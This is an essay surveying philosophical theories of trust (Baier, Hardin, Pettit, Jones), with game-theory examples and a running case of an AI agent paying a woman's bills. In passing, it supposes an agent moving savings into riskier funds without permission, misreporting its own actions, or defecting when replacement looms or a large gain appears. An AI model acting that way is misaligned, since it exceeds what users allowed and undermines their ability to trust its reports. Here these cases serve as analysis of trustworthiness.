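# Theories of trust that do not require goodwill, and whether they allow AI systems to be trustworthy

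## Trust, reliance and the goodwill view

Trust is the attitude people take when they leave something they care about in another's power and count on the other to look after it. Trustworthiness is what makes such trust well placed. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, since people rely on alarm clocks and the weather without trusting them, but they have disagreed for four decades about what the extra element is. In 1986 Annette Baier gave what is probably the most influential answer, the other party's goodwill. Russell Hardin later proposed the trusted party's interest in keeping the relationship, Philip Pettit their responsiveness to being trusted, and Katherine Hawley their keeping of commitments. The disagreement matters for AI systems because they may well have no goodwill towards anybody. If trust requires goodwill, such systems can be reliable but not trustworthy,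 while the other theories leave open whether they can be trustworthy.

Suppose a woman gives an AI agent access to her bank account so that it can pay her bills. The agent is a language model connected to tools, here a browser and a payment system, so that its output carries out actions and the results feed into its next step. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions over and over. Developers shape these models partly through training by reward, in which the model attempts many tasks, people or other programs score the attempts, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the agent pays every bill on time for a year, the woman has good grounds to call it reliable. She cannot tell from the payment record alone whether it is also trustworthy,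 because that depends on what trustworthiness requires beyond reliability.

### What trust involves

Most of this literature follows Richard Holton in defining reliance on something as planning on the supposition that it will happen. A person can do this without being certain, so the woman relies on the agent once she stops keeping track of due dates, even if she has doubts about it.

Philosophers usually analyse trust as a three-place relation in which A (the trustor) trusts B (the trustee) to do X. The third place is included because people seldom trust anyone with everything. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier replaced the action with a thing, so that A trusts B with something A values. Her version shows how much the trustor leaves to the trustee's judgement. A child sent to post a letter may find the mailbox sealed and have to choose between bringing the letter home and leaving it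 on the ledge. The trustee also has to understand where the job ends. In another of Baier's examples, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he means it. An agent entrusted with a woman's savings would make the same mistake if it moved them into a riskier fund without her permission, even if she came out richer.

Discretion leaves the trustor vulnerable, in Baier's words, to "not yet noticed harm, or to disguised ill will". A surgeon or a plumber can pass off negligence as an honest judgement that turned out badly, so trusting them includes trusting them not to mislead us about how they used their discretion. This also applies to software that writes its own reports of what it has done.

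The woman could reduce the risk by checking every payment before it leaves the account. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, more monitoring means less trust past some threshold. Not every precaution has this effect. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car still trusts the teenager, whereas someone who secretly follows a driver home to check the route does not trust the driver. A cap on the agent's daily spending looks more like buying insurance, and approving each transaction looks more like following the driver.

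Trust also involves a belief that the trustee is competent. Karen Jones, whose 1996 theory developed Baier's, observed that "the incompetent deserve our trust almost as little as the malicious". Everyone in the debate accepts this, but they disagree about why a competent trustee does what the trustor counts on, and whether the reason matters.

### Baier's argument

Baier began with cases in which people still rely on others after they stop trusting them. After someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, people may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, but they no longer trust as they did. Blackmailers and advertisers also rely on other people's psychology without trusting anyone. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his regular habits, would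 have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

Baier based her argument on the contrast between trust, which can be betrayed or at least let down, and mere reliance, which can only be disappointed. She traced the difference to what the trustor was relying on. If she relied on someone's habit, fear or greed and the expected behaviour didn't follow, she made a bad forecast. If she relied on someone's goodwill and it failed, she finds out how little she mattered to that person, and feels betrayed in response. As a first approximation, Baier therefore described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to the absence of good will.

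On her view, minimal goodwill is enough, and the grounds for expecting goodwill or care need not be sentimental. A child who feels less loved than her siblings may still trust her parents with her health and success, knowing that they care about both out of pride or a wish to perpetuate the family name.

Two cases in Kelsall's *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'* (2022) show the appeal of the goodwill view. In the first, Charlie keeps John's secret, as he promised, but only because John is rich and Charlie wants his favour. If John learned this, he would be hurt and slow to confide in Charlie again, even though Charlie never failed him. In the second, Dracula's servant Renfield obeys out of a fear and a craving for immortality so strong that nothing could make him waver, while Van Helsing stands by his friends out of goodwill but might desert them in some unlikely circumstance. Renfield is more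 reliable, yet few people would call him more trustworthy. Kelsall, however, thinks these intuitions come from the relationship and not from trust as such. John trusted Charlie *as a friend*, and friends are supposed to have certain motives. If that is right, a person who uses an AI agent as a clerk may not need to ask about its motives.

Jones held in 1996 that trust combines optimism that the trustee's goodwill and competence will extend to the matter at hand with an expectation that the thought "she is counting on me" will move the trustee directly and favourably. She applied this to machines herself: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". The artificial agents she had in mind seem to be firms and government bodies, which have wills in a loose sense. On either version, paying the bills would have to express some regard for the woman. If training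 by reward has produced only a dependable habit of prompt payment, she can rely on the agent but not trust it, just as Kant's neighbours only relied on his regular walk.

### Objections to goodwill

People often seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well. Baier considered such cases and replied that the goodwill required is minimal. Someone who walks into a deserted library trusts the other readers with her safety for the moment and with little else. This reply works less well for two examples that *Demoralising Trust* takes from Amy Mullin, in which we trust a regular chess partner to play seriously and an adversary to be civil in front of mutual acquaintances. The adversary may bear us ill will, but we can still trust him to be civil if he respects the norms of civility.

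Goodwill alone also seems insufficient for trust. When a mere acquaintance starts to count on someone as a close friend, the trust is unwelcome because the person minds being counted on, not being thought well-meaning. A theory that mentions only goodwill leaves out this counting on, which Jones included in the second part of her definition.

Holton's confidence trickster is harder to deal with. The trickster relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money, but he does not trust her. Cogley's *Trust and the Trickster Problem* (2012) showed that Jones's second condition does not help. Cogley imagined Bernard Madoff, the financier who ran a vast investment fraud, telling a prospective victim that the deal will collapse without her share. Madoff believes, correctly, that she is kind and competent and will be moved by the thought that he is counting on her. He meets every condition in Jones's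 definition of trust, yet it would be absurd for him to complain of betrayal if she turned him down.

Holton proposed that trust is reliance from the "participant stance". People take this stance towards those they hold responsible for their actions, and it brings a readiness to feel betrayed. Pamela Hieronymi developed the idea by linking the stance to a concern with the other person's reasons. Cogley objected that drivers at a crossroads rely on one another for reasons they understand well, such as the wish to avoid crashes and fines. A driver who is cut off may be angry, but has not been betrayed.

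His repair starts from betrayal, which he took to be distress at the rupture of an important relationship. In friendship, marriage or parenthood, each party owes the other goodwill and should be moved by the fact that the other is counting on it. To trust someone is to believe that she will show goodwill because she owes it. Madoff knows that his victim owes him no goodwill, so he does not trust her. On this view, trust includes a normative expectation, meaning that the trustor predicts that the trustee will show goodwill and also expects it of her as something she ought to do.

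The repair deals with the trickster, but it also narrows what counts as trust. Customers say they trust their dry cleaner, who is not a friend. Cogley replied that a customer who gets her shirt back torn is angry and disappointed but does not feel betrayed, so this may not be trust in the relevant sense. He left open whether doctors and patients qualify. A bill-paying agent is much closer to the dry cleaner than to a friend, so on Cogley's account relying on it would probably not count as trust, even before anyone looked into its motives.

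Jones eventually gave up on goodwill for a different reason. She could not find a usable meaning for the word. If goodwill is friendly feeling, the theory is too narrow, because people trust doctors who are not fond of them. So in 1996 she had let it cover benevolence, honesty and conscientiousness too. By 2012 she thought this turned goodwill into a "meaningless catchall", a label for some positive motive that might not even concern the trustor. She also rejected the weaker requirement that the trusted person merely lack ill will. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of the 2012 article, she imagines someone who snarls at the whole world one morning and still comes through for the people counting on them.

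### Views without goodwill

The simplest alternative treats trust as a prediction about what someone will do, whatever her motive. Jones called theories of this type risk-assessment views. For the sociologist Diego Gambetta, to trust someone is to think it probable enough that she will do something helpful, or at least harmless, to consider cooperating with her. Her motive could be fear or vanity. On this view the woman's question is easy to answer, since a year of punctual payments is the right kind of evidence. But the view also implies that Kant's neighbours trust him, so it no longer distinguishes trust from reliance.

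Nickel (2017), in *Being Pragmatic about Trust*, describes a game in which Francesca can give George $20, which he will turn into $80, and George then decides how much to hand back. Francesca pays because she guesses that George takes her for an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Most philosophers would deny that she trusts him, but Nickel argues that social scientists who want to know how cooperation starts have no reason to deny it, because her payment can begin a stable partnership just as well as one made in the belief that George is kind. His other example is the French explorer La Salle's meeting with an Illinois settlement in North America, where armed strangers with almost no shared institutions showed each other peace pipes and were soon eating together. It would be far-fetched to claim that either side had a considered belief in the other's goodwill.

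Jones also judged concepts by their usefulness, but she came to the opposite conclusion. She argued that if "trustworthy" covers everyone who will perform, whether from terror or from love, then nothing unites the people it covers, and there can be no general account of how to make people more trustworthy. The two arguments answer different questions. Nickel's concerns how cooperation arises among parties who know little about each other. Someone deciding how much to hand over to an AI agent must also consider whether its good record will last once circumstances change, which depends partly on what produced the record.

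Hardin, Pettit and Hawley all do without goodwill, but they deny different things. Critics sometimes group them with risk-assessment accounts, as *Demoralising Trust* does with Pettit's 1995 paper. Hardin still requires a particular motive, but he replaces goodwill with self-interest. The trustee must count the trustor's interests among its own because it wants the relationship to continue. An agent that regularly paid the bills by rote would not qualify, because it would need some stake in its future dealings with the woman.

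Responsiveness theories, which include Pettit's work and Jones's later theory, are more permissive. For Jones in 2012, a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. She may do so out of friendship or professional conscience, but not out of indifference or ill will, because an indifferent or hostile person has no tendency to see another's dependence as a reason. Jones also excluded fear. Her test was to imagine an occasion with no prospect of punishment, on which the frightened person would stop caring whether anyone was counting on her. One could try the same test on an AI agent by removing any penalty or oversight its good behaviour might depend on.

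Hawley dropped motives from her account. For her, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. This differs from risk assessment because the commitment creates a normative expectation. Kant's neighbours could rely on his regular walks to tell the time, but he had never committed to walking on schedule, so they had no such expectation of him. On Hawley's view, it doesn't matter why the agent pays the bills, but it must have a commitment to pay them, and it is not obvious that software can have one.

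## Hardin from 1993: trust and the other party's interests

Russell Hardin was a political scientist who studied why self-interested people cooperate, and his theory of trust rests on the idea that being trustworthy is often in a person's own interest. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, an essay better known in its 1993 version, looked at trust from the position of an ordinary person deciding whom to rely on. He argued, against theories concerned with the objective risk of trusting, that people can act only on what they happen to know, and that much of this comes from experience. Someone who was often cheated early in life will expect little of people, take few chances on them, and so miss many dealings that would have gone well. Hardin gave the full theory in his 2002 book, *Trust and Trustworthiness*.

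### Encapsulated interest

Hardin held that when A trusts B to do X, A has an expectation based on evidence. *The Conditions of Trust* (Pope, 2024) quotes him as writing that trust is "little more than knowledge". The only motives that matter in his account are B's, because they make B trustworthy.

B's motive is to keep the relationship going. In the definition, which the research project InterPARES Trust reproduces in its terminology database, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests".

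This requires more than interests that happen to coincide. Suppose a jeweller hires a night guard, whose presence also protects the bakery next door. The baker can rely on the guard as long as the jeweller has stock worth stealing, but if the jeweller moves away the guard goes too, and no one has taken the baker's interests into account. A plumber who wants to keep a customer, by contrast, has a reason to find out what she wants and to do it even when it is inconvenient, because her satisfaction affects whether she calls him again. Hardin made the same point about Kant's neighbours. To trust Kant to take his walk, they would have had to think of him as "having their interests at heart in deciding to take his walk". *The Problem of Trust* (Faulkner 2017) quotes this phrase from the 2002 book.

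On Hardin's theory, goodwill can make the plumber trustworthy, but he need not like his customer. The sociologist Karen Cook, in *Trust in Society* (2001), explains that B may identify with A so closely that her welfare matters to him for its own sake, as a child's welfare matters to its mother. According to Cook, the definition leaves out acts that people do purely because they are right. Oddly, a stranger who returns a lost wallet on principle would not count as trustworthy in Hardin's sense. Hardin softened this result by calling encapsulated interest one of the most important and commonplace reasons for thinking someone trustworthy, which leaves room for other reasons.

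### The trust game

In Nickel's example, Francesca's dealings with George have the structure of an economics experiment called the trust game. In a simple version, the trustor can keep 10 or send it to the trustee. If she sends it, the experimenter turns it into 40, and the trustee either keeps it all or returns 20. If the two play once and care only about money, he will keep everything. She can foresee this, so she sends nothing and ends with 10 while he ends with 0, although both could have had 20.

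Now suppose that they play repeatedly, and that she stops sending for good the first time he cheats. Cheating brings him 40 once and nothing afterwards. Returning half brings him 20 in every round, but later rounds count for less, because he may be impatient and because the relationship may end for some outside reason. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much a payoff in the next round is worth to him now. If δ is 0.9, then 20 in the next round is worth 18 today, and 20 in the round after that is worth 16.2. The whole stream of payments is worth

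20 + 20δ + 20δ² + … = 20/(1 − δ).

Returning half is at least as good for him as cheating when

20/(1 − δ) ≥ 40, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

At a δ of 0.9, honesty is worth 200 to him and cheating 40. At 0.3, honesty is worth only about 29, so he does better to take the money. If she expects an amount r back out of the 40, honesty pays when δ ≥ r/40. A trustor content with 12 can therefore deal with a fairly impatient trustee (δ = 0.3), while one who insists on 30 needs a patient one (δ = 0.75). Whenever the condition holds, he also has an interest in her getting money back, because returning it keeps her sending.

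The calculation fails if both players know which round is the last. In the last of ten rounds, the trustee has no further dealings to protect, so he keeps the 40, and the trustor, expecting this, sends nothing. The trustee then has nothing to protect in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A long relationship therefore supports trust only if it has no known end.

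Hardin began his 2002 book with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant colonel in charge of army funds secretly lends them to a merchant, Trifonov, between audits, and each time Trifonov repays them with interest and a present. When the colonel loses his post and asks for the last loan back, Trifonov denies that he ever received any money. His years of prompt repayment were good evidence that he wanted the next loan, but no evidence of what he would do once the loans were ending.

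Real players cooperate more than the theory predicts. According to a review of the essay collection *Trust and Reciprocity* (2004), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that participants in such experiments do not seem to reason backwards from the end, and that their cooperation declines slowly over the rounds. Game theorists have also shown that a small chance of meeting an honest trustee can be enough to sustain cooperation for most of a finite game, because a selfish trustee then gains by passing for an honest one until near the end, when he cheats.

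### Reputation and institutions

The trust game models what Hardin called one-way trust, where only one party is exposed. Another of his examples is a worker who spends years learning skills that are useful only to her present employer. In mutual trust both parties are exposed, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Hardin also discussed "thick" relationships within a fairly close group, whose members tell one another about bad behaviour. According to the review of *Trust and Reciprocity*, he thought that a trustee in a repeated one-way relationship wants the next exchange, partners in mutual trust do not want the other to pull out, and members of a close group worry about their reputations.

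Reputation can give people a reason to be honest when they would otherwise be too impatient. Suppose the trustee in the example deals with four trustors in every round, and all of them stop sending once he cheats any one of them. Cheating one gains him 20 now and costs him 80 in every later round, so a δ of 0.2 is enough to keep him honest. If he can cheat all four at once, before they can warn each other, the threshold goes back up to 0.5.

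Courts and supervisors also give people selfish reasons to behave well, but Hardin treated these mostly as substitutes for trust. In *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), Cook, Hardin and the political scientist Margaret Levi argued that a society can work well with little trust. Business partners can trade without trusting each other if the state enforces their contracts, and an employer who monitors her staff can give great responsibility to someone she does not trust. These substitutes are hard to distinguish from trust as Hardin defined it, since fear of a court and fear of losing a customer are both self-interested. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in *The Political Economy of Trust* (2009), built on Hardin's approach but warned that if institutional incentives explain everything, it is hard to speak meaningfully of trust. Institutions may also help trust develop. Cook reports the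 sociologist Carol Heimer's suggestion that protection against large losses lets people take small risks with each other and learn from the results.

### Traders and herders

The best-known historical evidence that reputation can keep people honest at a distance comes from the economist Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi traders, which he began publishing in 1989. The traders were Jewish merchants around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, and many of their letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. A merchant who sent goods abroad depended on an agent there, who could lie about the price or keep the proceeds. Greif argued that the merchants hired one another as agents, shared news about agents, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member of the group. Around 1055, word spread that an agent in Jerusalem, Abun ben Zedaka, had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as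 Sicily stopped dealing with him until he had paid compensation.

Greif also explained why merchants who had lost nothing would join a boycott. A known cheat expects little future work from anyone, so he has less to lose by cheating again. Merchants would therefore have to pay him more to keep him honest than they would pay an agent with a clean record.

The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this account in 2012, arguing that the letters contain little evidence of collective boycotts and that the traders often turned to courts. Greif defended his reading in a reply. Even if he is right, we cannot tell from the letters why agents were honest. Many of the traders had family ties or friendships as well as a common religion, and any of these could partly explain the agents' honesty.

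Cook describes an example from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger's fieldwork among the Orma, cattle herders in north-eastern Kenya. Owners used to send their sons to remote camps with the herds. As more sons went to school, owners had to hire outsiders they could not easily watch. They paid these herders more than the market wage and treated some of them as adopted sons. The extra pay gave a herder more to lose and was also a sign that the owner valued him, and over time owners needed to supervise less. Ensminger thought the case fitted encapsulated interest well. It does, but partly because the theory is broad enough to cover both a herder who looks after the cattle to keep a good job and one who has come to think of the owner as a father.

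### Objections and replies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sexist employer as an objection to Hardin's view. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them, and he wants to keep them because he likes to daydream about having sex with them. The women have an interest in not being objectified, but since they don't know about his daydreams, he can ignore that interest and still serve enough of their other interests to make them stay. He seems to satisfy Hardin's condition, yet the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they found out why they had their jobs.

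Hardin's three-place relation offers a partial reply, because the women could be right to trust the employer to pay them on time but wrong to trust him to respect them. But his motive makes even their pay less secure than it looks, since an employee who stops attracting him may lose her protection. Pope discusses Baier's test that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of what it rests on. The plumber's customers know that he wants their business and still call him, whereas the employer's arrangement would probably collapse if he and the women both recognized his motive. A defender of Hardin could add this test to the theory without reintroducing goodwill.

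The encyclopedia concludes too quickly from the case that encapsulated interest describes only reliability. The theory does distinguish the plumber, who responds to his customer's interests, from the jeweller's guard, who does not respond to the baker's. Faulkner makes the objection more carefully. He argues that an opportunist also responds to the fact that someone depends on him, and that the trustworthy person differs by doing the appropriate thing. On Hardin's theory, the colonel misjudged Trifonov's incentives. Most people would add that Trifonov wronged him, but the theory cannot account for the normative expectation that Trifonov violated.

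The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi used "assurance" for the expectation that people will behave well because it is in their interest, and "trust" for the expectation that others care what happens to us. Much of what Hardin describes would be assurance. Hardin could perhaps give up the word "trust" without losing much, since he mainly wanted to know when a person has good reason to leave something in someone else's care. For that purpose, it helps to know whether someone's honesty depends on repeat business or affection, because different events would end it in each case.

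Hardin has more trouble explaining why strangers cooperate when they will never meet again. In 1995 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe had anonymous pairs play a single round of the trust game, in which the sender had $10 and the experimenters tripled any money sent. Thirty of the 32 senders sent something. On average they sent $5.16 and got $4.66 back, whereas purely selfish trustees would have returned nothing. Faulkner points out that encapsulated interest cannot explain this, because acting as if a relationship will continue has no value when it won't.

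Some of that money may have had little to do with trust. The review of *Trust and Reciprocity* cites work by the economist Jim Cox suggesting that people send money partly out of altruism, without expecting a return, and other studies in which the game seems to measure willingness to take risks. Hardin's emphasis on experience also helps explain why people send money, since those whom others have mostly treated well have some reason to take a chance on a stranger, but it does not explain why the stranger pays them back.

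I think the best course for Hardin's side is to admit that some people are honest for other reasons, and to claim the rest.

Experiments by T. K. Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues in the same collection fit this division. When people played a prisoner's dilemma once, about 30 per cent cooperated, and changing the payoffs made no significant difference. When they played repeatedly, the payoffs affected cooperation as the researchers had predicted.

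The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that honesty is in a person's self-interest even in single encounters. As Faulkner sets out his view, people who are disposed to keep fair bargains do better overall because others refuse to deal with those who are not. This argument works only if people can tell honest partners from imitators or already know that most people are honest, and a trustor who knows nothing about the stranger she is dealing with can do neither.

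Pope raises a different kind of case, in which parents give money to a child with a poor record in the hope of teaching responsibility. They seem to trust the child without believing that the child will prove trustworthy. Hardin distinguished trusting from entrusting, so he could answer that these parents only entrust the money to the child. Pope thinks that refusing to call such cases trust risks assuming what is in dispute.

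### Power

The philosopher Lawrence Becker complained that trust of Hardin's kind is no different from knowledge and power. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, answers with an example of Hardin's. A gunman who holds a gun to someone's head has power over that person and knows that the person has an overwhelming interest in obeying. The gunman can be so sure of this that trust is irrelevant.

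Hardin, Cook and Levi also thought that large inequalities of power undermine trust, because the stronger party has little reason to care whether the relationship continues. In the trust game, suppose that a trustee who cheats can find new partners, who bring him w in each later round. Returning half is then worthwhile only if δ ≥ 20/(40 − w). With no other partners the threshold is 0.5, as before, and if w is 10 it rises to about 0.67. If w is 20, he can replace everything he loses, so cheating is better for him however patient he is.

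The extreme case is a ruler whom nobody can punish. Farrell argues in *Absolute power can be a terrible weakness* (2025) that such a ruler has no incentive to keep promises, so nobody has a reason to believe them, and potential allies stay away. The ruler would gain from accepting some limits, since others could then risk dealing with him. Farrell developed this argument after a conversation with Hardin and Levi.

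*Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange*, by Oliver Schilke, Martin Reimann and Cook, varied how much participants depended on their partners and found that the weaker participants trusted more than the powerful ones did. Powerful people tend to have many partners to choose from, as the researchers explained in Time, so a rational actor in the weaker position should be wary of them. The researchers attributed the weaker participants' greater trust to motivated thinking. If so, the result does not contradict Hardin's view of who is trustworthy, but it does suggest that dependent people will often trust where they have little reason to.

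### What an AI would need

On Hardin's theory, an AI system could be trustworthy without goodwill, but it would have to meet other conditions. It would need interests of its own, so that things could go better or worse for it. Training by reward can make an agent pay its debts promptly without giving it anything to gain or lose by doing so. The system would also need a stake in future dealings, with no known end to them. It would have less reason to be reliable if its developer might soon replace it or if it could seize a very large gain at once. It would also have to value its relationship with the user, or its reputation among people she might warn, enough to give her interests weight in what it does.

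The user would need evidence of all this, because Hardin thinks trust can only be as good as the trustor's knowledge. A year of punctual payments is not enough, since Trifonov's record was just as good until the last loan. She may find it easier to judge the company that sells the agent. It wants her subscription and expects to stay in business, but it has millions of other customers and would lose little if she left. Its concern for its reputation probably protects her more than its interest in keeping her as a customer.

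## Pettit from 1995: proving reliable because one is trusted

Hardin's theory could not explain why strangers who will never meet again return money in the trust game. In *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offered an explanation that does not depend on a continuing relationship. Most people like others to think well of them. Trusting someone shows a good opinion of him, which he would lose by letting the truster down. Being trusted therefore gives him a reason to be reliable that he did not have before. Pettit called the disposition to respond in this way trust-responsiveness.

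### Trusting reliance

One of Pettit's examples is a bus driver. Suppose a visitor to an unfamiliar city boards a bus and asks the driver to tell her when they reach her stop. Like every passenger, she relies on him to follow the route, which he can do without knowing she exists. But her request lets him know that she in particular is depending on him, and she expects this to matter to him.

Pettit's definition of trusting reliance has three clauses. The trustor relies on the trustee to do something. She believes that the trustee is aware of her reliance. And she expects that the trustee, being well disposed towards her, will see her reliance as a further reason to do it. The reliance of Kant's neighbours does not meet the second clause, since they had no reason to think he knew they set their clocks by his walks.

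Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, restated the distinction as one between static and dynamic reliance. A pedestrian's reliance is static when she steps onto a crossing because she is confident about what drivers will do, much as she might rely on a bridge. It becomes dynamic when she lets a driver see that she is relying on him and expects this to give him an extra motive to prove reliable. Pettit wanted to avoid a dilemma in which trust is either a well-founded prediction, and so mere reliance, or a leap of faith, and so irrational. If we have good grounds to expect people to respond to trust, then trusting them can be rational and still differ from relying on a bridge.

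The extra motive need not make the trustee more likely to perform, because he may already have had enough reason to. Pettit held, against Hardin, that a trustor who is almost certain that her trustee will perform still trusts him, because she leaves him free to betray her even if she is sure that he won't.

### Loyalty, virtue and prudence

Pettit's first explanation for why the driver would respond is that he may be trustworthy, which for Pettit means having a stable disposition that manifest reliance can engage. He named three such dispositions. A loyal person responds because the trustor is a friend or associate, and a virtuous person because he does not like to let down anybody who depends on him. A prudent person responds because he sees the trustor's reliance as an opportunity for future cooperation that would benefit them both. Hardin's plumber is prudent in this sense, so Pettit's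 theory includes encapsulated interest as one source of trustworthiness among several.

None of this is much help to a trustor who knows nothing about the other person's character. Pettit's more original argument is meant for her, and it has three premises:

1. People want others to think well of them, and want this partly for its own sake.
2. An act of trust normally shows that the trustor thinks well of the trustee.
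3. The trustee will lose this good opinion if he lets the trustor down.

Suppose a shopkeeper hands a new assistant the keys and asks him to lock up. She is treating him as someone who will not rob her, and this is more convincing than a compliment because she risks a loss. If he values her good opinion, he has a new reason not to steal, since he would lose it. Pettit described this as "a sort of bootstraps operation", in which taking the risk of trusting someone makes that person more likely to prove reliable.

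Witnesses strengthen the effect. If the shopkeeper hands over the keys in front of the other staff, she also tells them that the assistant is honest, and he stands to lose their regard as well as hers. Suppose stealing is worth 10 to him and her good opinion is worth 30. If p is the chance that she finds out, honesty is at least as good for him when 30p ≥ 10, so p must be at least a third. If three colleagues would also hear of the theft, and he values the opinion of each at 10, he risks losing 60, and a chance of one in six is enough.

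### Is trust-responsiveness a kind of trustworthiness?

Pettit did not think that wanting to be admired makes someone trustworthy. People admire loyalty, virtue and, to a lesser degree, prudence, but they don't admire this desire. A trustor who relies on it treats the trustee *as if* he were trustworthy, whether or not he is. The "cunning" in Pettit's title is that trusting someone can draw good results from a rather unimpressive motive.

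This restriction matters less if trustworthiness is whatever makes trust well placed, since the shopkeeper's trust turns out well whether the assistant is honest or vain. But it does affect the circumstances in which she can trust him. An honest assistant would not have stolen from the till even if she had shown no confidence in him, whereas the vain one is reliable only while he believes that stealing would lose him her good opinion.

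The definition also brings back some of the goodwill that Pettit's theory is supposed to do without. It requires the trustor to expect the trustee to be well disposed towards her, which is very like expecting the goodwill that Baier thought necessary. The clause could be read weakly, so that being well disposed means only being ready to count her reliance as a reason to act. A vain assistant would then qualify, though it is odd to call him well disposed towards his employer when he mainly cares how he looks to her. The 2004 definition drops the phrase and requires only that the trustor expect her reliance to give the trustee an extra motive or reason. Pettit can therefore explain why people prove reliable without appealing to goodwill, but it is harder to remove goodwill from his 1995 account of what trustors believe.

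### Institutions that leave room for trust

In the last section of the 1995 paper, Pettit described the conditions that trust-responsiveness needs to work. An act of trust can express a good opinion only where people believe that at least some of their fellows are loyal, virtuous or prudent. In a society where everyone assumes that everyone else is a crook, handing over the keys would look foolish, and nobody would feel honoured by it. People also need enough protection from disaster to take the first risk.

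Pettit was wary of heavy regulation for a related reason. If a camera covers the till and a theft means certain dismissal, the shopkeeper learns nothing about the assistant from his honesty, so he cannot earn her esteem by it. Penalties may still keep him honest, but they remove esteem as a possible further reason, which matters if the camera breaks. Pettit did see a need for some legal protection, since without it few people could risk trusting strangers at all.

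### Saying it aloud, and breaches that nobody sees

Suppose the shopkeeper tells the assistant, "I know nothing about your character, but you clearly like to be admired, so I'm sure you won't steal." She has told him that she does not think him honest. If he locks up and goes home without stealing, she will attribute it to vanity, and he will not gain the esteem that was supposed to motivate him. Pettit's mechanism therefore fails Baier's test that proper trust should survive both parties knowing what it rests on.

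The shopkeeper could keep quiet, but the assistant may guess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, the philosopher Victoria McGeer objected that trust resting on the desire for esteem is not dependable, and so not rational, because it fails once trustees recognise it as a cunning attempt to manage them.

Pettit had considered the problem in 2004. He replied that people rarely see through the mechanism because of the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to explain behaviour by character even when the situation explains it just as well. The assistant may know that he stayed honest to keep the shopkeeper's regard, but he will expect her to conclude that he is an honest man. Pettit thought this bias was too deeply rooted to disappear.

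Pettit's reply makes trust-responsiveness depend on a widespread mistake, and it requires that people attribute others' behaviour to character more readily than they do their own behaviour. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle combined 173 studies of that difference and found an average effect close to zero. Even if Pettit was right about most people, his reply gives little reassurance to a trustor dealing with someone who understands the theory. A better defence may be that people usually have mixed motives. A trustor can believe that someone is fairly honest and also likes to be thought so, and she can admit to believing both without insulting him.

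Secret breaches are a more serious difficulty. In the example above, the assistant did better by stealing once the chance of discovery fell below a third. With no chance of discovery, even the strongest desire for esteem would not have stopped him, because he could take the money and keep her good opinion. The desire for esteem also gives him a reason to hide what he has done, so it may make his reports less reliable while making his conduct more reliable. Pettit allowed that people may want esteem partly because it helps them to think well of themselves. Such a person might take no pleasure in praise he knew he had not earned, but his reliability would then depend on his conscience, which is closer to virtue than to a desire for esteem.

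### Strangers on the Internet

In a 2004 paper, Pettit applied the theory to people who have met only online and concluded that they cannot rationally trust one another. He argued that in ordinary life we judge character from three kinds of evidence: the face (a person's expressions and bearing), the frame (how he gets on with others we already know), and the file (the record we keep, often without noticing, of how he has behaved). Someone we have met only online has no visible face and no companions we know, and he can discard his name whenever his file becomes embarrassing. Pettit compared him to Gyges in Plato's *Republic*, whose ring made him invisible and so let him do as he liked.

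The desire for esteem does not fill the gap, because both parties know that neither can judge the other's character. If a woman sends money to a man she has met only in a chat room, he cannot take it as a sign that she thinks well of him, since she has no basis for that opinion. He will conclude, in Pettit's terms, that she is an idiot or a trickster.

This seems too strong. Auction sites were already publishing ratings of their sellers when Pettit wrote, and a seller who changed names would lose a good record built up over years. Pettit did allow that *personas* can earn trust, as when someone gives good advice on a forum for years under an invented name, and that technology might one day supply the missing evidence about real people. But a buyer seldom needs to know who a seller is offline, as long as the seller's name is hard to replace and cheating shows up in the record attached to it.

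### Jones on being counted on

Karen Jones kept the idea that trustees respond to reliance but dropped the dependence on esteem. She developed her 2012 theory of trustworthiness as responsiveness to being counted on by asking why people need such a concept in addition to reliability. Her answer, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, is that a river cannot take account of people's plans, though they can make it less dangerous by building embankments, whereas another person can notice that someone's plans depend on her and act because of it. The first person can also count on her doing so. Jones held that the word "trustworthy" picks out this ability so that people can encourage it.

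Jones described grounds such as friendship and professional conscience as background conditions because they explain why "he's counting on me" matters to a person without replacing it as her reason for acting. Similarly, a compassionate man helps because someone needs help, and he need not be thinking about his own compassion.

Jones denied that self-interest could play this background role. Hardin's Trifonov met the colonel's expectations only as long as it was profitable. Jones made a similar objection to Pettit. Seeking esteem doesn't reliably lead a person to do what others are counting on her to do, because she can often win more admiration by doing something else. A volunteer who has promised to look after the coats at a charity dinner may be tempted to give a speech instead. Jones did think esteem contributed indirectly to trustworthiness, because we tend to like people who seem to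 like us, and liking someone is a good background for caring whether we let them down.

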